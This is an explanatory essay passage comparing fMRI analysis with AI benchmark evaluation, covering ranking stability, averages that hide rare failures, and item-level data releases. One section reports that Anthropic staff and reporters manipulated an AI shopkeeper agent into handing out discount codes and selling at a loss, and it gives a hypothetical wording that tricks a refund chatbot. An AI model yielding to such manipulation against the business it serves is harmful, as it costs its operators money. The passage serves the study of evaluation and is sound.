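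A benchmark can still rank models usefully after years of competition. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes how researchers competed on one collection of photographs, ImageNet, for nearly a decade. The models' accuracies did not carry over to other datasets, but their ranking largely did, even on a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. Hardt doesn't expect rankings to be as stable on benchmarks that combine many language tasks. Language models differ in how much test-like material they have trained on, and adding weak models to a combined ranking can change the order of the best ones.

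### Users who look for weak inputs

Anthropic's employees were not typical customers of the AI shopkeeper. Anthropic reports that when they could chat with it, they "immediately tried to get it to misbehave". They talked it into handing out discount codes and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The company later tried the idea in newsrooms, where reporters manipulated the agent. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), the losses were over $1,000.

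Users who exploit a model's weakness make the inputs that trigger it more common. Suppose a certain wording persuades a shop's chatbot to grant an unjustified refund 80% of the time, and one customer in 10,000 uses it. The chatbot then grants such refunds to 0.008% of customers. If the trick spreads and 2% of customers use it, the rate rises to 1.6%, although the model hasn't changed. A brain region's mean carries no comparable risk, because noticing an active patch doesn't make it grow.

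### Two similarities that remain

In both fields, researchers can keep the detailed results and reanalyse them. Andreella and colleagues did this with brain maps from 20 studies in the public archive NeuroVault. An earlier comparison on the same maps favoured a rival to their method of calculating lower limits, but it did not use the settings they recommend. With those settings, their method did better in almost every case. They have an interest in this result, but other researchers can check it because the maps and code are public.

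*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes storing each of a model's answers with the exact input and settings that produced it, so that others can reinterpret the answer. If the evaluator publishes these records along with the average score, averaging loses no information.

In both fields, even the smallest unit is an average. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a study of songbirds, explains that the fMRI signal reflects the combined activity of many neurons. A preference for one sound shows up only if many neurons in the same place share it. If half the neurons in a voxel, the smallest unit of an fMRI image, prefer one song and half prefer another, their preferences can cancel, so that the voxel responds equally to both.

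According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, blood flow could in principle reveal activity at a scale of hundreds of micrometres, but researchers typically use voxels several millimetres wide to get a clear enough signal. A voxel 3 mm wide contains 1,000 cubes 0.3 mm wide. If only one cube responds and all contribute equally, the voxel's signal changes by a thousandth of that cube's response.

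When a model answers a benchmark question several times, its score on that question is an average. A score of 98% over 50 answers hides one wrong answer, which may be harmless or dangerous. The evaluator can still read that answer if someone saved it, but no new analysis of a brain scan will recover the activity of a single neuron. The score also covers only one wording of the question, and language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

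The table shows which ideas from brain imaging apply to benchmarks.

| Idea or method | Does it transfer? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of dilution and cancellation | Yes | The share of active units becomes the weight of the failing subset |
| Choice between an average and a search of single units | Yes | It depends on whether the failure is diffuse or concentrated |
| Selecting units on one set of data and measuring them on another | Yes | The second set needs new questions, not just new answers |
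| Lower limits on the number of active units in any set | Yes | Each item needs a valid *p*-value, usually from repeated answers |
| Limit on accuracy from shared noise | In part | It applies to causes that affect many items, such as a grading rule |
| Spatial clustering methods | Only with a chosen measure of similarity | Items have no physical neighbours |
| Complete coverage of the group | No | A benchmark samples an open-ended set of inputs |
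| Conclusions about a population of people | No | A benchmark run usually tests one version of one model |
| Assumption that nobody has optimized the result | No | Developers work to raise scores, and users may look for weak inputs |
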